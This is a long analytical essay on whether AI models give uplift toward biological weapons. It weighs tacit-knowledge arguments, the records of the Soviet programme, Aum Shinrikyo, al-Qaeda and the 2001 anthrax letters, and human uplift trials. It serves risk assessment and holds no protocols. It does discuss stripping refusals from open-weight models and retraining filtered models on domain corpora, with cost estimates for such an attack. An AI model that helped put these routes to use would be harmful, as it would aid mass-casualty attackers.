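Even an organisation's own records may not be enough once its experts have left. In the early 2000s the US government wanted to make more of a foam for its Trident missile warheads, but many of the specialists had retired, and the work ran into technical problems and rising costs. Published papers leave out even more. Egert cites a controversial influenza study that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, but was published as an eight-page article.

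Secrecy makes all this worse, because tacit knowledge spreads when people work side by side and talk freely, and a covert programme has to limit who knows what. A scientist with a problem may not know that someone in another building has solved it. Managers also choose staff they trust, who may not be the most competent, and incompetent staff can use the secrecy to hide their failures. Ouagrham-Gormley therefore values the Biological Weapons Convention, even though it has no inspection system, because it drove the remaining programmes underground.

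Her distinction between personal and communal knowledge also changed her mind about a policy. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid weapons scientists to stay at their old facilities so that they wouldn't sell their skills abroad. She thought this sensible at the time, but later concluded that the payments had helped to preserve a dangerous capability at facilities where the knowledge belonged to teams. Leitenberg reports that virtually no proliferation seems to have come from the Soviet programme. That could be because the knowledge was hard to move or because the payments worked.

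People are often poor judges of how much tacit knowledge they have. Soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether a terrorist group could build such a weapon. He said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the stages, he thought of something else the group would need to know at each one, and he eventually conceded that it was not so simple. Veterans of the American programme reacted the same way. These conversations are weak evidence about what terrorists can do, but they are a good reason to be careful when an expert judges that a set of documents is complete.

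### The case against tacit knowledge as a barrier

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge. Their RAND paper warns that this creates a false sense of security. A blog post by a University of Virginia researcher, *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), gives a useful account of their reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

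1. Tacit knowledge, as people usually define it, is knowledge that its owner cannot easily put into words.
2. What we call tacit knowledge in a technical project is really a bundle of separate abilities, such as choosing between methods or working out why something failed.
3. Someone can put guidance on each of these abilities into words.
4. An AI model can learn to give that guidance.
5. So a motivated person doesn't need an apprenticeship to get it.

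They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry from the internet to build a bomb as evidence that people can do without an apprenticeship. They also held conversations with three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for evidence that models can give the guidance. They report that the models gave accurate instructions for a laboratory task involving a live virus, and conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

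The conversations are good evidence for the fourth step but much weaker evidence for the fifth, because an expert who finds an answer accurate has not shown that a beginner could follow it. A beginner did succeed in the Norwegian case, but he worked with chemicals, and Ouagrham-Gormley's argument depends partly on living organisms being less predictable than chemicals. Brent and McKelvey regard his work as more complex than the laboratory techniques in question. Even if they are right, he is one person, selected because he succeeded.

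Ouagrham-Gormley replies that people who lack expertise cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong, and that recent experiments have found critical errors in such advice. She also objects to analysts defining tacit knowledge as tips that a colleague could explain. Some of it does consist of such tips, but she thinks this definition leaves out the unconscious and communal kinds. When the host of the interview asked about an AI assistant that could look at a dish of cells and judge whether they were healthy, she doubted that a machine could ever completely take over that kind of judgement.

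Other assessments have moved towards Brent and McKelvey's view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that AI systems can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge and help people with problems in real time over video and audio. The Belfer Center writes that AI tools can substitute for knowledge that used to take decades of experience. Models have also improved a lot since 2024, so errors found in older ones are a poor guide to how often current ones mislead a beginner.

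Both sides accept that experienced people know useful things they have never written down, and that some of this knowledge could be written down. They disagree about how much could not be, and how much that matters. The Stepnogorsk story gives a very rough idea of the proportions. If adapting the process took three of the five years, filling the gaps in the documents took about two, which a perfect written substitute for the visiting experts might have saved. The other three went on experiments at the site, which advice could perhaps have shortened but not replaced.

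How much the data would help an attacker depends on who is right. If Brent and McKelvey are, retraining a filtered model on a sufficiently good domain corpus could restore a lot of practical help. Ouagrham-Gormley's view implies that a tester who gives the attacker every document in the field is providing less help than it appears. Trials that compare how people do laboratory work with and without a model are a better way to settle this than more historical research.

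### Gaps in the record

Ouagrham-Gormley's book covers only five programmes, four run by states and the fifth by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Montgomery wanted a table comparing them on factors such as management, foreign help and money. Ouagrham-Gormley answered that the factors interact in such complex ways that a table might oversimplify them. If so, nobody can say how much of the programmes' trouble came from missing tacit knowledge. Iraq, for example, had the wrong specialists, a violent regime, extreme secrecy and a lost war, and removing any one of these might have changed the result.

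The records are also very incomplete, so some apparent failures may be successes that remain secret. Carus notes that even Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote the most detailed account of the Soviet programme, found nothing about the laboratories that served the intelligence services, and learned only the code names of some projects. Carus finds it hard to believe that such an enormous programme had military capabilities as limited as the surviving evidence suggests. Three Russian defence ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg was writing in 2014.

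Hymans raises a different worry, about how success is judged. Armies want weapons that they can store, aim and rely on, and that will not harm their own troops. A group that only wants to kill people does not need all those qualities. In 1979 a Soviet facility in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, and Hymans writes that tens of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the city. Ouagrham-Gormley answers that this was an accident with an unfinished product, not a weapon. She is right about the definition, but Hymans's point still limits what we can learn from the cases, because a programme can fail to meet its generals' requirements and still be extremely dangerous.

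Technology has also changed since these programmes, the most recent of which had ended or shrunk long before modern gene editing, let alone language models. Ouagrham-Gormley observes that people have predicted easy bioweapons after every major advance since the 1980s, and that each new tool has brought new problems that take expertise to solve. She has been right so far. But unlike a gene-editing kit, a language model may help its user work out why an experiment failed, so the earlier false alarms are only partly reassuring about AI.

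### What a state would gain from a downloaded model

A developer can safely assume that a state with a serious weapons programme has domain data, probably better than any outside tester's. The generous assumption about an attacker's data is therefore realistic for such a state, and filtering a model's training data will do little to hinder it.

The same history suggests that the model would be a fairly small part of what such a state can do. An invented example shows why. Suppose a programme needs data, practical skill and an organisation that holds together. It already has the data. It has a 50 per cent chance of acquiring the skill and a 40 per cent chance of staying organised for long enough, and the two are independent. Its chance of success is

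1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent.

A better corpus doesn't change the total, because the first number is already 1. If a model retrained on the programme's own records raises the chance of acquiring the skill to 60 per cent, the total rises to 24 per cent. In a programme as badly run as Iraq's, where the last number might be 10 per cent, the same model would raise the total only from 5 to 6 per cent.

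A gain of four percentage points could still matter a great deal for a weapon of this kind, and it may affect more than one factor. A model with access to every laboratory's reports could spread a solution that secrecy would otherwise confine to one laboratory. Security officers who limit what scientists may read would presumably also limit which reports the model can access, but some might not.

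States also differ in how much they need a published model. A government with its own AI industry can train one, so another company's release changes little for it. Iraq in the 1980s is a more worrying precedent. It had money, foreign equipment and political support, but its main shortage was people with the right expertise. A government in that position today could collect the technical literature but not understand it, so it would have more to gain than the Soviet Union from a model that could explain it.

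## What terrorist groups and lone attackers had to work with

Unlike a state, which can order scientists to work on a weapon, a terrorist group has to recruit them and hide the work from the police, usually with far less money. Terrorist groups are also closer than states to the attackers that most developers of open-weight models worry about. A model retrained on a good corpus might have helped past groups a lot if they failed because they lacked information, but much less if they had the information and failed anyway.

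Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or other airborne biological weapons. One was by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, and the other was the anthrax letters sent through the US mail in 2001. Al-Qaeda's programme in Afghanistan is a useful third case, although it ended before any attack.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and gradually became a cult that wanted to bring about the apocalypse. Bleek puts its membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) gives staff estimates of 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, most of them in Russia, and cites Japanese government estimates that the cult owned about $1 billion in assets. Members handed over their possessions,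 and the cult ran computer shops and noodle restaurants, extorted money from towns, and sold its leader's bath water at $20 a bottle.

Aum also had scientists. It organised itself like a government, and its science ministry reportedly had more than 300 members. The chief chemist held a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because Aum had better research facilities than his university. The head of the biological work had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral research in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

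The cult could also get technical documents that were not public. It recruited soldiers, police officers and employees of technology companies. Members broke into a Mitsubishi Heavy Industries factory and an NEC laboratory to look for research data. When police arrested a man over the NEC burglary, they found the names of dozens of Aum members who worked for major electronics and chemical companies. The burglars were looking for data on conventional arms and lasers, but their break-ins show that a well-organised group without state backing can go after data that companies keep private.

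Bleek writes that Aum was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. It tried repeatedly between 1990 and 1993 to attack people with biological agents but apparently harmed nobody. Its chemical weapons were much more effective. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), the cult's two attacks with the nerve agent sarin, in 1994 and 1995, killed 20 people and made thousands ill.

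Most of what outsiders know about the cult's biological work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), which is based on interviews and correspondence with former leaders. When the study came out, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said that biological work requires a "hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training in chemistry can follow a recipe. He also noted that the head of the cult's biological work had trained in a different specialism from the one it required.

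Aum's chemical and biological programmes make an unusually good comparison because one organisation ran both, under the same leader and with the same wealth and secrecy. These shared factors can't easily explain why only the chemical programme killed people. But the chemist had trained in the right field, while the biologist's training was not quite right for the work. Danzig and colleagues also found that the chemical programme could buy what it needed more easily. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from the difficulty of working with living organisms and how much from having the wrong person in charge.

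Aum also had management problems that more information could not have solved. Senior members exaggerated their projects' progress to please the leader, Shoko Asahara. The police seldom took notice of the cult, but they disrupted its work whenever they did. In 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and Aum, expecting a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities.

Bleek concludes that if the cult had overcome one obstacle to its biological programme, another would probably have stopped it. He also thinks the failure had as much to do with bungling as with the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might get further. Better information might have removed one obstacle and left the others in place, so it is hard to say how much it would have helped Aum.

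### Al-Qaeda before 2001

Asahara reportedly decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time, but al-Qaeda's leaders took such warnings as a reason to pursue biological weapons. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to a colleague that they had become aware of these weapons only because the enemy kept expressing concern about them. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. The message survives because a *Wall Street Journal* reporter in Kabul bought two computers that the seller said had been stolen from an al-Qaeda commander's office.

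Zawahiri had read most of one book on the subject and attached a list of other books and journal articles for his colleague to find, so he could identify published sources without help. But he wrote that "looking for a specialist is the fastest, safest, and cheapest way", while the group continued its own research.

The programme started the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Aum was willing to spend hundreds of times as much on its unconventional weapons. Al-Qaeda could probably have afforded more. Harmouch (2025) reports in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* that it paid $1.5 million for uranium in the 1990s.

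The first specialist was Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist who worked for a government research council. He wrote to Zawahiri from Europe about a scientific conference and a visit to a secure laboratory, but he achieved little and complained about a lack of money. Zawahiri was unhappy with his results and attitude, and dismissed him in 2000.

Al-Qaeda found his successor, Yazid Sufaat, through an allied group in Southeast Asia. Sufaat was a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps with a bachelor's degree from a university in California. He worked in Kandahar until the US-led invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory. He later asked a scientist at an Indonesian institute to help him restart the programme. The scientist refused, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December.

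Accounts differ on how far al-Qaeda got. The Combating Terrorism Center's article reports that Rauf failed to get the agent he was looking for, while Harmouch writes that Rauf and Sufaat obtained it. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 US inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, mentions intelligence that supports Harmouch's version but adds that questions remain about its reliability.

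The Commission, which reviewed classified material, called the programme extensive and well organised. People with special training ran two of its sites, and investigators found scientific articles and handwritten notes at a training camp. Even so, the Commission judged that US agencies' pre-war view was right and that al-Qaeda had limited ability to cause mass casualties with such weapons.

Harmouch, who runs a consultancy that works for governments on counterterrorism, argues that al-Qaeda had both the ambition and the technical capability, and that relentless pressure from the United States and its allies prevented an attack. The pressure was real, but the evidence does not establish that the group had the technical capability. An invasion ended al-Qaeda's programme after about two years, so nobody knows whether the programme would have succeeded. The record shows that its leaders had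 some of the literature and spent much of those two years looking for people who could use it.

Al-Qaeda's ambitions also make its record hard to interpret. In *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, Mowatt-Larssen suggests that disruption may explain why no attack happened, but that the leaders may also have been unwilling to settle for anything smaller than 9/11. He led the US government's work on this question after 2001, and reports that Zawahiri cancelled a planned chemical attack on the New York subway for "something better". The absence of small attacks therefore doesn't show that al-Qaeda was incapable of them.

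### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and the US Congress. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five of them died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). Aum and al-Qaeda wanted to carry out much larger attacks, but neither group's biological programme is known to have killed anyone.

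The US government closed the case after more than eight years with the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). The accompanying announcement, *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation* (2010), states that Bruce Ivins, a federal vaccine researcher, planned and carried out the attacks alone.

If the Justice Department is right, the attacker was himself a specialist whose employer had already given him a laboratory, unpublished results and experienced colleagues, so he did not have to collect literature, steal files or recruit an expert. It is hard to see what a language model would have added, with or without a good corpus.

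The case against Ivins never reached court because he killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could file the charges they were preparing, according to The Black Vault's *Amerithrax Investigation*. Investigators had earlier suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill, but later ruled him out.

The National Research Council's committee then examined the science behind the investigation. It agreed with the FBI about which organism the letters mainly contained. But it found that the available scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). The Washington Times (2011) reported that the committee thought the FBI's scientific data had provided leads but could not rule out other sources.

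The committee's job was to assess the scientific methods, so its finding doesn't settle whether Ivins was guilty. But it does mean we should be careful about using the letters as proof of what insiders can do. If the attacker was an outsider, the lesson would be more worrying, because that person would have managed what Aum could not.

### Comparing the three cases

| Case | Type of attacker | Published sources | Specialist data | Experienced people |
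|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Large, rich group | Good access through university-trained members | Burgled companies for documents in other fields | Many trained scientists, but apparently little practice in the biological work |
| Al-Qaeda, 1999–2001 | Organised group with a tiny budget for this work | Some books and journal articles | Little sign of any | A microbiologist until 2000, then a science graduate |
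| 2001 letters | Alleged lone insider | Full access | Through his job | Himself and his colleagues |

All three attackers could get published sources, but they differed much more in their access to experienced people. This fits the view that Aum and al-Qaeda needed more than literature, though three cases can't prove it. The alleged insider also had a well-equipped workplace and a legitimate reason to be there, either of which might have mattered as much as his experience. He may also have had smaller aims.

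None of the three attackers was a novice working alone, the case many safety frameworks are designed around. Sufaat comes closest, but he had a degree, an army background and an organisation behind him. Anders Behring Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist whom Brent and McKelvey cite for teaching himself to build a bomb, is a better match. Bleek notes that Breivik also recommended biological weapons in his manifesto, but that no evidence has emerged that he had any or could have made them. He may never have seriously tried, so we can learn little from his case about whether a determined beginner would fail.

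### Collecting papers and building a corpus

Aum and al-Qaeda could both gather scientific literature. It does not follow that either could have built a domain corpus fit for training a model. A person who wants to learn about a subject needs a few good sources, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' corpus, which their attack went through twice, came to about 150 million tokens. If a novel is about 100,000 tokens long, that is

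150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1,500 novels.

Zawahiri's reading list was much smaller than that. But Glarou and Jaggi's filtered medical model caught up after training on about one novel's worth of text, which a single book could supply. His list might therefore have been more than enough or far too small, depending on which experiment is a better guide to a large modern model. Neither experiment shows whether the text he had in mind was suitable for the purpose.

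Poor-quality data would have been a problem for less capable attackers. The Combating Terrorism Center article found that the jihadist manuals available online barely covered biological agents, and it called some of their instructions useless. A small cell that trained a model on its own movement's writing would mostly teach it mistakes. Finding better data requires knowing which sources to trust, and a group without a specialist may not know.

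An attacker with al-Qaeda's 1999 budget of $4,000 could afford the computing for O'Brien and colleagues' attack but not the data, unless the data was already available or cheap to prepare. Each run costs $50 to $170, so $4,000 would pay for between 23 and 80 runs. The corpus would cost $20,000 at the low end of their estimate, five times the budget.

Aum could easily have paid for both, and it had people who could have learned to do the work. It owned a computer retailer, and one of its senior members, Fumihiro Joyu, had a master's degree in artificial intelligence. Of the attackers in these cases, Aum most resembles the one in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, who has technical skill and a seven-figure budget. A developer worried about groups like Aum can plausibly assume that the attacker has good data, though nobody has shown that such a group could pick the right documents.

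Neither group had any reason to collect thousands of documents in the 1990s, so the fact that they didn't is no evidence that they couldn't have. Today, an AI system could do much of the sorting. The documents an attacker collected to read in the 1990s are at best a rough guide to what the same attacker could collect now to train a model.

### The cases nobody found

Researchers know about these programmes because someone carried out an attack, the police made arrests, or soldiers or journalists happened to find documents. A group that quietly gave up after six months would probably have left no trace. If there were many such groups, the known cases make non-state attackers look more capable than they usually are. A competent group still working in secret would also be missing from the record, and its absence would make these attackers look less capable than they are.

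Governments have missed programmes of this kind before. Senate staff found that US agencies had not appreciated the danger from Aum until the subway attack, and quoted a senior law enforcement official admitting that "they weren't on our radar screen". An official at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center told the WMD Commission that the agencies had "entirely missed" the size of al-Qaeda's main biological programme, and might still not have understood it if they had not found a few pieces of paper in Afghanistan. Mowatt-Larssen warns that analysts of this threat tend to take a lack of information to mean there is no danger.

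Accounts of even a known group can change years later. In 1995 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations could report only that Aum might have attempted at least one biological attack, without success. Bleek, drawing on interviews by Danzig and colleagues, describes a series of attempts. Before those interviews, apparently nobody had questioned the key members in detail about the biological programme, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons that had killed people. The new information came from people recalling events up to two decades old, some of whom were on death row.

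Many groups also never try. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that, after Aum's attacks, several American public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. That period ended long ago without one, perhaps because such attacks are too difficult or because terrorists have preferred guns and bombs. RAND's *Implications of the Pandemic for Terrorist Interest in Biological Weapons* cites both reasons why Islamic State and al-Qaeda are unlikely to pursue biological weapons, though it does not rule this out.

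If groups stay away because the work is hard, a tool that makes it easier could increase the number who try, and past numbers would be a poor forecast. If they prefer other weapons, the tool may not matter much. Groups' motives also vary. The Combating Terrorism Center's *From the Editor* quotes Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek, who think the COVID-19 pandemic might encourage apocalyptic cults and some extremists to seek biological weapons but is more likely to discourage most other terrorist groups.

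So few cases also tell us very little about an attacker's chance of success. Suppose we count Aum and al-Qaeda as two independent attempts at mass killing with biological weapons, and suppose each had a 50 per cent chance of success. The chance that both would fail is

(1 − 0.5)² = 25 per cent.

Two failures are therefore not very surprising even if each attempt had an even chance of success. Better reasons to think the chance was much lower include the number of separate things that went wrong for Aum. A developer needs such reasons to conclude that the probability is small, because the fact that no terrorist group has done it isn't enough.

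### What modern AI changes

Harmouch thinks cheap laboratory tools and AI have greatly lowered the technical barriers, and even modestly trained people can now design pathogens. Much of the evidence for this concerns equipment and software that people can buy or download, and similar evidence misled analysts about Iraq. Aum is a useful check on this evidence because the cult could already buy almost anything it wanted.

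AI could make more difference to the search for a specialist. Zawahiri wanted someone who could advise him, and over two years he found one scientist he was unhappy with and one with a bachelor's degree. A capable model could have answered many of his questions straight away. The Indonesian scientist whom Sufaat approached could refuse, and could have gone to the police, but a downloaded open-weight model does neither once someone has removed its refusals.

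Al-Qaeda's own writings suggest that it still looks to people for expertise. Harmouch describes a book the group published in 2022, in which a late senior leader urged jihadists to place talented young people in leading universities and to work with scientists. The leader wrote it in 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so it does not show what the group would try today.

Better advice would probably not solve some of Aum's problems. A scientist who learns from a model that an experiment has failed may still tell the leader that it went well. Fear of the police would still lead a group to shut down its work, as Aum did in 1990. The insider case has probably changed least, since an experienced researcher in a well-equipped laboratory already had the expertise and equipment the others were looking for.

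## What trials show about AI help for people who can already search the literature

The groups in these historical cases had no language models, so we can't tell from their record how much one would have helped. Researchers can test this by giving a model to some people and not to others. In most such trials, the people without the model can use the internet. Anthropic, which has run several of these trials, argues that testers should compare AI with the most easily accessible alternative, which here is the internet.

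This choice makes the trials relevant to the claim that an attacker who already has the data gains little from a model. Everyone in them can look up published papers, public databases and teaching videos. If that access were enough, participants with AI should do no better than those without it. But search access is less useful than a domain corpus chosen by experts, because participants still have to pick the right documents out of millions of pages.

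### The first studies

Two studies from 2024 found little or no benefit. In a RAND exercise, people played attackers and wrote plans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the plans written with a language model were not significantly more or less viable than those written without one.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biology experts and 50 students, some of whom could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. OpenAI found "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. On a ten-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts with only the internet, while the difference for students was 0.25. GPT-4 may therefore have helped the experts more, though the study was too small to be sure.

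The models in both studies are now several generations old, and neither study involved laboratory work.

### Novices in a laboratory

Before 2025, the few hands-on trials were short or had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, run in summer 2025 by Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they had 39 four-hour sessions, working alone on five tasks that together form a harmless model of work with viruses. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions. Participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

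The trial randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Both groups could use search engines, online textbooks, databases and videos, but nobody could ask another person for help. The AI group could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The newest models at the start were Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available during the trial. None of the models had safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

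The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 per cent), as did five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If we apply that range to the internet group's 6.6 per cent, the AI group's true rate could plausibly be from under 2 per cent to about 17 per cent. The trial is compatible with AI reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

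The range is so wide because far fewer people finished than expected. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Outside experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

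The AI group did somewhat better on partial progress, getting further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. Still, it suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help beyond what the internet provided, and it makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely.

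The trial was easier than a real attempt because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project. But it was also harder, because they had only eight weeks, could not study the subject between sessions and could not work as a team. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

Even a precise laboratory result would not directly show how much AI raises the risk of an outbreak. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about a hypothetical future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

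### Bad advice and unpractised hands

One explanation for the result is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, which a chatbot could not give them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a delicate job teaches more than reading about it. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group lost confidence that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

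But the models also gave a lot of wrong advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' chats and notebooks with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND. They looked at one task that depended on a choice people could make at a computer before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, and 12 of them went on to finish the task:

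12 ÷ 56 = 21 per cent.

On those figures, most people had a good plan and failed at the bench. The notebooks told a different story. Many participants had requested several options, including the right one, and then used a wrong one. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate among them was

12 ÷ 29 = 41 per cent.

Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the people with bad plans might have failed even with good ones. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 did not finish, so practical skill probably mattered too. But it mattered less than the first analysis implied, and bad advice is easier for AI developers to fix than a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, and they expect that a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

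Another result from the trial weakens the case that tacit knowledge is a barrier. On one task that people usually learn from a mentor, novices did much better than Hong and colleagues had expected, even without AI. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that biosecurity specialists risk relying too heavily on inexperience as a barrier. The trial supports them on that task, but hardly anyone completed all three core tasks, which partly supports Ouagrham-Gormley's more cautious view.

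### Novices at a computer

Written tasks gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems solvable at a computer ("in silico"). (This Zhang is not the one who proposed profiles of attackers.) The study came from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The novices had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

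Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds, could program, and worked either only with AI or only without it. Everyone could search the internet. Those with AI could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Most of the models were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

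The abstract states that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The figure is really an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer and not the share of right answers. Novices without AI were right about 5 per cent of the time, so their odds were 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, which corresponds to

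0.22 ÷ 1.22 = 18 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues put it at just over 17 per cent. Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about three and a half, still a large gain for people who already had access to the public internet.

Novices with AI outscored experts who had the internet but no AI on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. This shows that a model can help more than expertise on some written questions, but it doesn't measure how much the same experts would have gained from using one.

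The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. Some participants probably trusted their own judgement when they should have trusted the model's, and others may have asked poor questions. As people get more used to AI, this gap could shrink and the measured uplift could rise even if the models don't change.

### Why written and laboratory results differ

Both trials tested mid-2025 models on novices and compared AI with the internet, so the difference in results probably has a lot to do with the tasks. Researchers were worried before either trial, because nobody knew whether a novice could turn a model's good answers into successful work. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, one of the laboratory trial's authors recalls that o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

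Hong and colleagues suggest one reason they might not. Experts usually write the questions in AI tests, using the right technical terms and including the relevant details. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know which details matter, what to ask next or whether the answer is wrong.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, so they may leave out the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary lab work. A domain corpus made of papers would have the same limitation.

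*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested newer models by giving AI agents the private records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asking them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The test had no human users, so it does not measure uplift, but it suggests that more text alone would not fix the problem. Working scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

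The two results could also be consistent with each other. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project needs a sound plan and successful laboratory work, and that the laboratory work succeeds one time in ten with or without AI. If AI raises the chance of a sound plan from 5 to 17 per cent, the overall chance of success rises from

0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 per cent

to

0.17 × 0.1 = 1.7 per cent.

Success and the plan both become more than three times as likely. But in a laboratory trial with 75 people in each group, we would expect about 0.4 successes without AI and 1.3 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A laboratory trial that finds no effect is therefore compatible with a real and fairly large relative gain from a small starting point.

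### What developers have found with newer models

By late 2026 the models in both trials were more than a year old. If open-weight models trail closed ones in biology by only a few months, as they do in hacking, people can now download better models than the novices used. AI developers have tested newer closed models, but with far fewer people.

Anthropic's planning trials gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources or the internet and Claude. Zhang and colleagues report that participants got notable uplift in the trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. They also point out that earlier uplift studies were extremely small, some with 8 to 10 participants.

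Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes two relevant trials. In the first, five teams planned a catastrophic biological attack using a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Each team had a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic describes no comparison group for these teams, so the uplift is the participants' own estimate. In the second trial, on chemistry, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift there too, but three people are too few to show how large it was.

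A harmless exercise in the same system card is more informative about expertise. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours on a plan to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist scored higher on scientific quality and feasibility than every team with one.

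Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, and its *System Card* (2026) reports that this time the specialists came out slightly ahead, though the graders still could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. Anthropic concludes that the model largely closes the expertise gap on this task. That may be right, but Anthropic describes no teams that worked without the model, so we do not know how big the gap was before the model helped. With five or six teams per exercise, one unusually good team could also change the result.

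In the same system card, biology experts who tried to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift. On Anthropic's scale, a 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert gave it a 4, the score for advice as good as a world-leading expert's. People who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them into their plans.

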